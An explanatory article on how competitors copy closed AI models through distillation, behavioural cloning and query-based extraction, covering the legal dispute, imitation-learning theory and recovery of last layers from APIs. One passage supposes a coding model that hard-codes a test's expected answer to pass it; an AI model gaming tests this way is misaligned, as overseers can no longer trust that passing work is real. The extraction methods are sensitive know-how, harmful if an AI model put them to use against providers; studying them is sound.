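# How competitors copy AI systems from their behaviour, and what this does to a lead

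## What a competitor can observe and what it can copy

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell access to them through chat products and through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its outputs. Competitors can buy this access, directly or through others, and use the answers as examples of how a strong system handles problems to improve their own systems. People have argued publicly since at least January 2025 about how much this helps a developer that trails (the follower) catch up with the one that has the most capable system (the leader). That month, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), OpenAI accused the Chinese start-up DeepSeek of training on OpenAI's models.

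A system's strategy is the rule it has learned for choosing what to do in each situation. For a language model, the situation is all the text in its input, including the request, the files it has opened and the results of earlier commands. The action is the next stretch of text, which may be a sentence for the user or a command to a tool. In situation *s*, the model gives each possible action *a* a probability, π(*a* | *s*), and picks one according to those probabilities. The model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine the probabilities.

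A customer picks *s* and receives one draw of *a* from π. Repeating the same request a thousand times would give a fair estimate of π for that situation, but would not show what the system does in situations nobody tried. The seller keeps the parameters, and the customer can't simply work them out from the outputs, because many settings of the parameters produce identical behaviour. For example, shuffling a network's internal units, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. The outputs do still carry some evidence about the system that produced them.

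### What the customer sees

A competitor can observe a system's answers, which no seller can withhold. Users normally also see summaries of the model's reasoning and its interactions with tools, according to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

Competitors cannot see most of a model's reasoning. Current models write a long step-by-step text, the reasoning trace, before they answer. OpenAI hid this text when it introduced its o1 models in September 2024, and Willison remarked at the time, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, that customers would pay for tokens (words or pieces of words) they could not see. The other large sellers now do much the same. No setting described in Anthropic's *Thinking* returns the raw trace. Instead, a second model writes a summary, which customers have to request on Anthropic's newer models. Google also returns summaries from its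 Gemini models. The hidden reasoning can be most of the output. In a sample record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so the customer could read at most 162 of the tokens billed.

Rivals want the traces because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they can contain information that the final answer leaves out. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, said in Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) that teaching a model the reasoning behind an answer is much harder than teaching it the right answer. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, are the exception to this secrecy. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to process the full reasoning of the company's open-weight model. Its hosted models do not provide their full reasoning.

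Tool actions are harder to hide. When a model works on a customer's own machine, its commands and file edits must arrive there in full to take effect.

Token probabilities would be more useful to a rival than any single answer. They show the probability the model gave to alternatives at each point in the text, so the customer sees part of π directly. Sellers have largely stopped offering them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can request them only with reasoning switched off, which is possible on the cheaper GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

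Any paying customer can see a model's price, its speed and the number of hidden tokens it generates. These are weak evidence of the model's size and of how much computation it used on a problem, because the price includes an unknown profit margin and OpenAI sells the same model, Astra, at more than one speed.

### How training works, and where a rival's outputs fit in

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original, narrower sense, which goes back to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that customers of an API cannot do this, since they never receive the necessary information, and that what people now call distillation is better described as making synthetic data: collect a stronger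 model's text and train your own to predict it. (The Luna exception makes "cannot" a little too strong, though not for the models a follower would most like to copy.)

A follower can use this material at each stage of training. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) usefully outlines the stages. CNAS is a Washington think tank that wants the US government to act against this kind of distillation.

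In pre-training, a model gains broad knowledge by learning to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, including much of the public internet. A competitor can add text written by a stronger model, such as worked solutions to problems. It can also use the stronger model to find duplicates, errors and junk in the text it already has. The stronger model then shapes the training data even if none of its own writing is included. Interconnects suggests that most distillation is of this fairly benign kind, using a great many tokens to clean up existing data.

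A competitor can use another model's outputs most directly in supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of Chinese documents, describes a small case from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

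In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, something scores the attempt, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. A competitor can use a rival's model to score the attempts. CNAS observes that checking a sum doesn't require a very capable model, but checking whether a program still has all its connected features after being rewritten in another programming language does.

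In reinforcement learning, the student model has to generate its own attempts at problems, because the rival's model cannot supply them. Interconnects points out that generating these attempts takes most of the computing used in reinforcement learning, so copying does not relieve a follower's shortage of chips. CNAS replies, in effect, that a model that has seen better examples in fine-tuning solves more of the problems it meets in reinforcement learning, which gives it more successes to learn from. The two claims are compatible, because imitation can give the student a better starting point without supplying the computing needed for the rest of its training. Experiments are needed to determine how much each part matters.

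On-policy distillation combines the two kinds of learning. The student produces the attempts, and the teacher scores or corrects them. In the usual form the teacher grades every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one reward for the whole attempt. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, cites the report on Alibaba's Qwen3, according to which on-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computing time. But grading every token requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, which closed models mostly do not reveal, so a rival has to make do with grades and corrections in words.

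### A standard method, and a quarrel about permission

Developers routinely distil models, usually from ones they own. Google distilled Gemma 3 from a large teacher model. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each field and then distilled the experts into one model, DeepSeek-V4, and NVIDIA did something similar with more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. OpenAI sells tools that let customers distil its models for their own purposes.

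The dispute over distillation is about permission. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body for the large AI developers, treats distillation as authorised when it happens inside a company or under a permissive licence. It is unauthorised when the teacher model's owner forbids it. For instance, OpenAI's services agreement generally bars customers from using outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The article adds that the accusations against the two companies mainly concern possible breaches of such agreements, and that no court has established that the alleged conduct took place. NDTV says outright that distillation is not illegal. It also reports that when the US Commerce Department raised the matter in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation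 as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property.

The accusers do not all mean the same thing by "adversarial" distillation or distillation "attacks". CNAS reserves the term for unauthorised extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary or firms under its jurisdiction, so an American start-up that broke the same contract in the same way would fall outside the definition. The rule against training competitors predates the current alarm. Interconnects reports that American academics and builders of open models worried about the rule in 2022 and 2023, and that no seller took action against the smaller ones.

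The technique is the same with or without permission. Two developers could have the same file of questions and answers, one with a licence and one without, and train identical student models on it. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that each method on its list has benign uses, which makes forbidden uses hard to detect.

### Three routes out of one coding session

A competitor with access to a closed model can train its own model on the outputs. It can also probe the closed model by sending it chosen inputs to infer its parameters, design or rules of behaviour, or have engineers read the outputs for ideas.

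A coding task shows the difference. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the model notes, "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token" (a login credential), and then edits a file called auth.py. Suppose the session began when a programmer complained that an app logs people out after an hour. The model searches the code, opens two files and runs a test, which fails. It writes the note, makes the edit, runs the test again, sees it pass, and reports what it changed. If the programmer used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, a log of the session is now on the programmer's disk. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna reports that his own logs contained an encrypted string of about 600 characters in place of the reasoning text.

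A follower that trains on outputs splits the log into pairs, each made up of everything up to a given step and the action the model took next. The student learns to predict that action from what came before it, a method called behavioural cloning. Nobody on the follower's staff has to understand why the model opened those two files first. One session would teach the student almost nothing, so the follower needs many thousands, covering all sorts of bugs, and ideally keeps only those in which the test passed at the end.

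Someone probing the model would have little interest in the log itself and would start changing the task it records. They might test whether the model still finds the fault when a comment in the code attributes it to a different file, how the number of hidden tokens grows with the length of the program, and whether the model always runs a test before it edits or only when one is already available. The result is a belief about how the system works, held with more or less confidence, and the probing need not produce any training data.

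An engineer looking for ideas may need only one session with a competitor's product. She notices that it writes a short progress note before each edit, thinks this might keep a long task on track, and builds the same behaviour into her company's system. Nothing from the transcript enters a training set. She still has to test whether the idea works, using her own model and computers.

The routes can overlap. The Frontier Model Forum describes rivals who submit a chain of reasoning and ask the model to criticise it. They can train on the criticism and also use it to infer how the model structures a problem.

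Competitors can also catch up without observing a system's behaviour. A thief who steals the parameters gets the whole model, including its behaviour in situations no customer has tried, and can run it the same day. American companies have spent heavily on preventing such theft, and CNAS complains that distillation bypasses those defences because it doesn't need the parameters. Employees who change jobs take know-how with them, including knowledge of what failed, which no transcript contains. Published papers also reveal methods to people who have never queried the model. The DeepSeek-V4 report, for example, describes how to train one student model from many expert models.

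### Copying a skill, learning the method, and measuring a lead

Apart from theft, these channels differ in whether the follower gets a capability or the method that produced it. A student model trained on enough coding sessions may fix login faults about as well as its teacher. The student's developer still does not know which practice problems the teacher trained on, how the teacher's developer scored the attempts, or which approaches it dropped. According to NDTV, the Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere.

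A copier can still match or beat its teacher on some tasks. Interconnects describes a period when Anthropic's mid-sized model, Sonnet, was ahead of its larger Opus, and attributes much of this to distillation from Opus inside the company. This is weaker evidence about what competitors can do, because Anthropic had the method behind Opus as well as its outputs.

A follower can also make a narrow copy on purpose, because it chooses the questions. According to Military Times, one unit of the Chinese military had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a domestic model on them so that the work could run entirely inside military networks. The unit didn't need GPT-3.5's other abilities.

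How far a follower is behind can be stated as a score gap or as a lag. The score gap is the difference between leader and follower on a test at one date. The lag is the time the follower needs to reach a level the leader has already reached. Suppose the leader scores 80 on 1 January and the follower scores 70, then reaches 80 on 1 September. The score gap in January was 10 points and the lag was eight months, so the follower improved at a rate of 15 points a year. If both developers speed up to 30 points a year, an eight-month lag becomes a 20-point gap, so the score gap widens even though the follower is no further behind in time. Near the top of a test, the score gap shrinks as both systems approach full marks, though the lag may be as long as before. The lag can't be measured until the follower reaches the leader's earlier score.

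Neither number shows how the follower reached its position. A lag could hold at eight months for years whether the follower copies nothing and keeps pace by its own work, or copies heavily and would have dropped further back without copying.

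## The theory of learning from another system's behaviour

### The distillation loss

A language model picks each token by computing a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turning the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that a student should learn from these probabilities because the probabilities of wrong answers contain information about how the teacher generalises. Correct labels alone lack this information. For example, an image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times higher than the chance it gives to a carrot.

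If the teacher's logit for token *i* is vᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/τ)

where τ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, which gives unlikely tokens more weight in training. The student turns its own logits into probabilities qᵢ at the same temperature, and training lowers the loss

−Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The training signal weakens by a factor of about τ² as the temperature rises, so Hinton and colleagues multiply the loss by τ² when they combine it with an ordinary loss on the correct labels. Once trained, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

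Suppose a teacher is completing the sentence "The login token has" and considers three words, "expired", "lapsed" and "vanished", with logits of 4, 2 and 0. At τ = 1 their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At τ = 2 they are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. One student has exactly the teacher's logits, and a second has the logits for "lapsed" and "vanished" swapped. At τ = 1 the loss is 0.44 for the first student and 0.64 for the second, so training pushes the second to correct the order. At τ = 2, with the factor of τ² included, the difference between their losses grows from 0.20 to 0.62.

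A customer who sees only text would most likely see the word "expired". Both students give it a probability of 0.867, so both have a loss of −ln 0.867, or 0.14, and the example does nothing to correct the second student. With enough examples the problem goes away, because sampled words follow the teacher's probabilities and the average loss over many samples is the same as before. But training on text is much noisier, because "vanished" would be missing from a fifth of all batches of 100 samples, and a long answer has thousands of points at which the teacher could have written something else.

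An experiment with handwritten digits shows how much a student network can learn from a teacher's probabilities. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the correct labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's probabilities at τ = 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, once they had raised its bias towards answering "3", which was too low. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits, information that the correct labels for those pictures don't contain.

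Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a large controlled study by Apple, tested the method on language models. Raising the temperature did not help, and τ = 1 gave the best students. They suggest that this is because text, unlike a picture of a digit, usually has several good continuations, and the teacher's original probabilities describe that ambiguity best. Training the student on the teacher's probabilities for only the 128 most probable tokens, out of about 32,000, raised its loss by 0.11, but giving ordinary text a 30% weight in training removed almost all of that increase. Students trained on only the teacher's single most probable token became overconfident, and longer training made this worse. A rival who collects answers at a setting that always returns the most probable token would have the same problem, since the answers no longer show how often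 the teacher would have produced other tokens.

### How small errors compound

If a student has a 99% chance of matching its teacher at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of matching the teacher on all of 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A departure isn't necessarily a failure, since there is usually more than one way to fix a login fault. But it can put the student in a situation missing from the teacher's logs, which cover only situations that resulted from the teacher's own earlier choices. If the student edits the wrong file at step 3, for example, it gets an error message at step 4 that the teacher never caused, and the logs contain no example of how to recover.

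Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get under behavioural cloning. Let a task have *T* steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and let ε be the chance that the student chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the *demonstrator* gets into. The student's expected total penalty then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εT². For ε = 0.01 and T = 20, that is 4 out of a possible 20. In the worst case, all the errors occur at the first step. An average error rate of 1% over 20 steps allows a rate of 20% at that step, and if an error there ruins all 20 steps, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 20 = 4. With errors spread evenly over the steps, the same reasoning gives about 2. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same quadratic worst case for students that learn from written reasoning.

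In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. After ordinary cloning, the student attempts the task itself, and the demonstrator supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the student reached. The student then retrains on all the data collected so far, including these corrections, and the cycle repeats. If the student ends up with an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, the bound falls from 4 to 0.2.

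That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. A student's own situations may be messier than the demonstrator's, so a 1% error rate may be harder to reach in them. Mistakes must also be repairable. If one wrong command deletes the only copy of a database, *u* can be as large as *T*, which brings the bound back to 4. The demonstrator also has to be available throughout training, and DAgger's own guarantee requires a number of rounds that grows with the length of the task.

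Plain cloning may be better than the old bound suggests. That bound takes the student's error rate as given, whereas *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses how quickly performance improves with the number of demonstrations. Its results apply to students that use the same parameters at every step, train with the logarithmic loss (the standard one for language models) and can in principle represent the teacher exactly. If the teacher never randomises, such a student's shortfall in performance grows only in proportion to the task's length. If the maximum total reward is also fixed, say 1 for a solved bug and 0 otherwise, the shortfall does not depend on length at all. This is because longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong, but each demonstration also holds more evidence about the shared parameters. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari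 game, students did not fall further short of their teachers on longer tasks, though the results for text were more mixed.

Language models do randomise, and Foster and colleagues found that quadratic growth can return for such teachers unless mistakes are recoverable. The student must also be able to represent the teacher, which is doubtful when a small model copies a powerful one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They found that even when some setting of the student's parameters would come close to the teacher over whole sequences, next-token training can produce a student whose error is larger by a factor that grows with sequence length. They proved that every objective that sums a loss over tokens has this problem, including those used with DAgger-style correction. A method that avoids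 it exists in theory but needs an impractical amount of computation.

A rival copying a reasoning model may have this problem even with a large student. The teacher may have written a thousand hidden tokens before choosing an edit, and the student has to produce the same edit from the visible text alone. Unless the student has learned to reason for itself, it may be unable to represent the teacher's rule.

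### Correction on the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation brings the idea behind DAgger to language models, with the teacher grading each token of a text *x* that the student wrote. Training lowers the average, over such texts, of

ln [ πₛ(x) / πₜ(x) ]

where πₛ(x) and πₜ(x) are the probabilities that student and teacher give to the text. This average is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is large when the student often writes things the teacher would hardly ever write. As *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) explains, the method changes which beginnings of texts the student practises on. If the student wanders off after a bad edit, the teacher's probabilities apply to that very situation.

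The reversed loss penalises omissions very lightly, which *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls mode-seeking. In the login example, a student that always writes "expired" and never the other two words has a reverse divergence of just 0.14, but its loss under the original formula would be infinite. A student trained this way may do one acceptable thing reliably without acquiring the teacher's full range, which could be enough for a competitor that only wants the task done. However, reversing the loss doesn't help by itself. When Busbridge and colleagues applied both losses to fixed text, the original gave the better student, with a loss on real text of 2.42 against 2.70. That measure favours students that cover every possibility, but the result still suggests that the benefit of on-policy distillation comes from training the student on its own attempts.

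A developer that holds both models can compute the reverse divergence directly, but a customer of a closed model mostly lacks πₜ(x).

A rival can partly copy a system from its text alone. DAgger needs only the action the teacher would take next, and the rival can ask a closed model for that by pasting in the student's half-finished session. The rival needs continued access because the student reaches new situations after every round of training, which an old file of the teacher's sessions can't cover. If the rival runs 1,000 sessions of 20 steps per round and asks for a correction at each step, ten rounds take 200,000 queries.

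Other methods replace the missing probabilities with a score for the whole answer. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists several, including scores that the teacher gives in words and marking schemes written for each prompt. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The student earns a higher reward when the discriminator rates its answer as more like the teacher's, and the two models train in alternation. The teacher only has to answer each prompt once, so a stored file of answers can be enough. Ye and colleagues report that this method consistently beat fine-tuning on the teacher's text, which *SODA* (2026) describes as the standard method for closed teachers.

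A discriminator guides the student less reliably than the teacher's own probabilities do. *Persistent Negatives* shows that the discriminator's reward depends on the student answers it was trained against, so the reward shifts as the student changes. To fix this, the paper proposes keeping a lasting set of comparisons alongside the new ones.

### Why the same behaviour fits many goals

A competitor could also try to infer the goal behind a system's choices, which, if correct, would help in situations that the logs don't cover. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the observed behaviour would be the best available, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) formalised the problem. For a candidate reward, let Q(*s*, *a*) be the total reward from taking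 action *a* in situation *s* and then acting as the observed system does. The candidate fits if, in every situation, the system's action has a Q at least as high as that of any alternative.

Far too many reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere does, since it makes all actions equally good, and multiplying any reward that fits by ten gives another that fits. Ng and Russell therefore preferred simple rewards that make the observed action clearly better than the next best. This method selects one reward, but it may not match the demonstrator's real goal.

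A coding model can either repair a fault, which takes effort valued at 0.1, or add a shortcut that takes no effort and returns the answer one particular test expects. Its goal might be to remove the fault or to pass the tests, and achieving the goal is worth 1. In every logged session the project has thorough tests, which the shortcut fails. Under either goal the repair is then worth 0.9 and the shortcut 0, so the model always repairs the fault, and even a million more such sessions would not show which goal it has. The goals lead to different behaviour in a new project whose only test is the one the shortcut passes. There, a model that aims to remove the fault still repairs it, but one that aims to pass the tests takes the shortcut, because the shortcut is now worth 1 and the repair 0.9.

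The method also assumes that the demonstrator chooses well. A language model makes mistakes, and an analyst who takes them for deliberate choices will infer a goal that the model doesn't have. Even if the demonstrator is perfect, an analyst can rule out candidate goals only by observing it in cases where those goals would lead to different choices. An outsider has to think of such cases and try them on the model.

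Behavioural cloning copies the teacher's actions without inferring its goal. A student trained on the logged sessions would have learned to repair faults in projects with thorough tests. Its choice in the project with one test depends on its earlier training and on which situations it treats as similar. It may therefore agree with the teacher in every case the follower checked, yet take the shortcut where the teacher would not, or avoid it where the teacher would take it.

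### Limits of size and fidelity

Copies are often inexact on inputs similar to their training data too. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton and colleagues found, mainly with image classifiers, that students often gave noticeably different probabilities from their teachers', even when a student was large enough to match its teacher perfectly. They attributed much of this to optimisation, meaning that training failed to find parameters that would have produced a match. They also found that a closer match to the teacher did not always make a student more accurate on new data.

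Busbridge and colleagues looked at how good a student can get, whether or not it resembles its teacher. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and measured each model's cross-entropy on real text (the average of −ln of the probability it gave to the next token, so lower is better). Their formula for the student's loss Lₛ is

Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) · [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁L̃))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

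Here Lₜ is the teacher's loss, *N* is the number of parameters in the student, *D* is the number of tokens it trains on, and L̃ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to 697 training runs. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. The teacher's size and training data don't appear because they affected the student only through Lₜ.

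The middle factor describes the capacity gap. When the teacher is weak compared with the student, this factor is small and the student's loss is close to the teacher's. As the teacher improves, Lₜ falls but the factor grows, because a much better model is harder for a small student to imitate. Past a certain point, the growth in the factor outweighs the fall in Lₜ, and a better teacher produces a worse student. In the experiments, the gap depended on how well each model could learn, which was only partly a matter of size. A follower with a weak base model may therefore do better by copying the leader's second-best system.

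Whether copying saves computation depends on who pays for the teacher. With the teacher's training included in the bill, Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always gave a better student for the same total computation. A follower copying a deployed model pays only for queries, because the leader has already paid for the training. Distillation is then cheaper up to a threshold that rises with the student's size. The paper puts the saving at roughly a quarter for a student of 500 million parameters and a half for one of 10 billion. (Its text attaches these figures to a scenario that includes the teacher's training, which contradicts its own finding about that scenario, so they are best treated as rough.)

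Beyond the threshold, ordinary training catches up with distillation. It also takes less computation to produce the best possible model of a given size, and the researchers suggest distilling first and switching later. A given teacher also helps a student less as the student improves. In one set of experiments, their smallest student, with 198 million parameters, gained from every teacher they tried, while a student with 1.82 billion gained only from the teachers trained with the most computation. If this carries over to frontier models, a follower gains less from copying as it gets closer to the leader.

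The law may not carry over well to copying closed models. It describes pre-training on full probability distributions, which closed models don't supply, and the largest model in the study is small by 2026 standards. The students were also too weak to show much on the study's tests of mathematics and broad knowledge. The law therefore gives little direct evidence about copying a skill such as debugging from a few thousand good examples.

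### When a student can pass its teacher

A student that copies everything its teacher does, including the errors, can at best match the teacher. To do better, the student needs information that an ordinary sample of the teacher's behaviour doesn't contain.

Filtering is the simplest way to add new information. Suppose a teacher has a 60% chance of solving each problem in a set on each attempt. If it makes four attempts at a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. A follower that keeps only the successes has a file of correct solutions to nearly all the problems, though problems the teacher never solves contribute nothing. A student that learned the file perfectly would beat a single attempt by the teacher on that set, and might also do better on similar problems. The new information is which attempts worked, and it comes from whatever checks them. If the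 check wrongly passes one failed attempt in ten, about 6% of the solutions in the file are wrong.

A student trained on several teachers can also be better than any one of them. In a speech recognition experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. A single network identified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly, the average of ten reached 61.1%, and one student trained on the averaged predictions reached 60.8%. Averaging cancels some of the mistakes that the networks don't share, so it helps less when the teachers all make the same mistakes.

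Teachers can also divide the work by field. According to Hugging Face, the expert teachers in pipelines such as DeepSeek-V4's are usually no bigger than the student. Each is a version of the same base model with further reinforcement learning in one field. Developers train them separately because skills gained in one stage of reinforcement learning tend to fade during the next. A student that learns from all of them may be slightly worse than the mathematics expert at mathematics but much better at everything else. A follower could do something similar with answers from several rival companies' models, if it can tell which model to trust on which task.

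A student can also outperform a weaker teacher by learning more than the teacher could. Busbridge and colleagues observed this when the student was larger than the teacher, but only with limited training. As the larger students trained on more of the teacher's predictions, their performance fell back towards the teacher's and they picked up its errors.

Another method pushes the student beyond the teacher, in the direction that training moved the teacher. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) treats on-policy distillation as reinforcement learning in which the reward for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by a reference model's, and then multiplies that reward by a factor above 1. If the reference model gives a useful token a probability of 60%, and the teacher gives it 80% and halves the probability of every other token, a factor of 1.5 makes the student aim for about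 87%. This helped in tests on mathematics and programming, but *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) cites work in which using the same factor for all tokens pushed students to extremes. For a small student with a large teacher, the best reference was the teacher's base model from before reinforcement learning. Customers of a closed model don't have access to that base model, and they usually can't see the probabilities either.

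Any follower with enough computing power and tasks whose results it can check can train its model further with reinforcement learning. The reward comes from the task, so the teacher's ability no longer limits the follower's. Imitation still matters at the start, because a batch of attempts without a success gives training nothing to reinforce. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in a batch of 16. If imitation first raises the rate to one in ten, the chance is 81%. From then on, the follower's progress depends on its own supply of problems, the reliability of its checks and the number of attempts it can run.

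## Probing a closed model to infer how it works

### Solving for a small model

An outsider can recover a simple model exactly. Suppose a bank sells access to a model that estimates the probability *p* that a payment is fraudulent. Its two inputs are the amount in thousands of dollars (x₁) and the age of the account in years (x₂), and it computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

This is a logistic regression. The customer doesn't know the parameters w₁, w₂ and b, but ln(p/(1 − p)) equals z, so every probability the bank returns gives one linear equation. Three well-chosen payments are enough to solve for all three:

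| Amount | Age | Probability returned | z | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.269 | −1.0 | b = −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 1.0 | w₁ + b = 1, so w₁ = 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.182 | −1.5 | w₂ + b = −1.5, so w₂ = −0.5 |

The customer can now work out the bank's answer for any payment without paying for a query. For $3,000 from a two-year-old account, z is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 and the probability is 98.2%. Rounding the probabilities to whole percentages would barely help the bank, since the customer would still get 1.99, −0.52 and −0.99. Returning only "fraud" or "not fraud" would help more, because each answer would show only which side of a dividing line the payment falls on. The customer could find the line with enough queries, but not the parameters, because multiplying all three by ten leaves every label unchanged.

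Research on extracting models from commercial prediction services began with *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). At the time, Amazon, Google and others let customers train models on data they uploaded, and some let the owner of a model charge other people for predictions. A logistic regression with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 parameters, and *d* + 1 queries were enough to copy every such model the researchers tried. This took 41 queries on average and never more than 113, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner trained on. The researchers also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on the live services. Two logistic regressions at Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries, and two decision trees at a company called BigML took 1,150 and 4,013. The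 copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. When the services withheld probabilities, some kinds of model took up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs.

Tramèr and colleagues also copied small neural networks. For one with 2,225 parameters, they used 11,125 queries, five for each parameter, to build a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. They could no longer solve the equations directly, so they had to search for parameters that fitted the answers. Such a search can stop at a set that fits well but isn't the right one.

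At five queries per parameter, copying a language model with 7 billion parameters would take 35 billion queries, if the method worked at all. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why methods for exact recovery don't carry over to language models. The best methods change an input very slightly and measure how the output changes, but a language model accepts only whole tokens. The methods also depend on a simple type of artificial neuron that most language models don't use, and they can't handle components such as attention, which relates each word to earlier ones. Probing a model of this size can give a rival a hint about the design, a weakness or a target to aim at, but rarely a working copy.

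### The last layer of a language model

In March 2024 two groups independently recovered a small part of some commercial language models. The last step in such a model turns a list of internal numbers into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The length of that list, the model's hidden width, is usually a few thousand, while GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so the logits can't vary freely.

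In a toy model with a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of three words, the last layer might turn two internal numbers, *a* and *b*, into the logits *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. Three prompts might give (2, 1, 3), (−1, 4, 3) and (5, 0, 5). The third logit is always the sum of the other two, so an outsider who sees the logits can tell that they depend on only two internal numbers, and how the last layer combines them. In a real model, each new set of logits is also independent of the earlier sets until the number of sets reaches the hidden width. After that, every new set is a linear combination of earlier ones.

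Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. For less than $20, they recovered the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that both widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers did not try to recover the whole last layer of either version, which would have cost an estimated $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

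The recovered layers were very close to the real ones, apart from an ambiguity that no number of queries can remove. If the toy model stored 2*a* instead of *a* and halved the parameters that multiply it, its logits would be the same. The last layer is also a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, it has 131 million parameters, about 2% of the total.

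The other group, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000. They measured a number between 4,600 and 4,650, but settled on 4,096 because widths are usually powers of two and faulty answers could only have made the count too high. Since most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about that many for each token. They noted that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network runs for each token. If the parameter estimate was right, followers could learn from it that a fairly small model could support a very popular product, which would help them decide what to build.

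Finlayson and colleagues point out that knowing a closed model's width does not improve a rival's own model. Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer.

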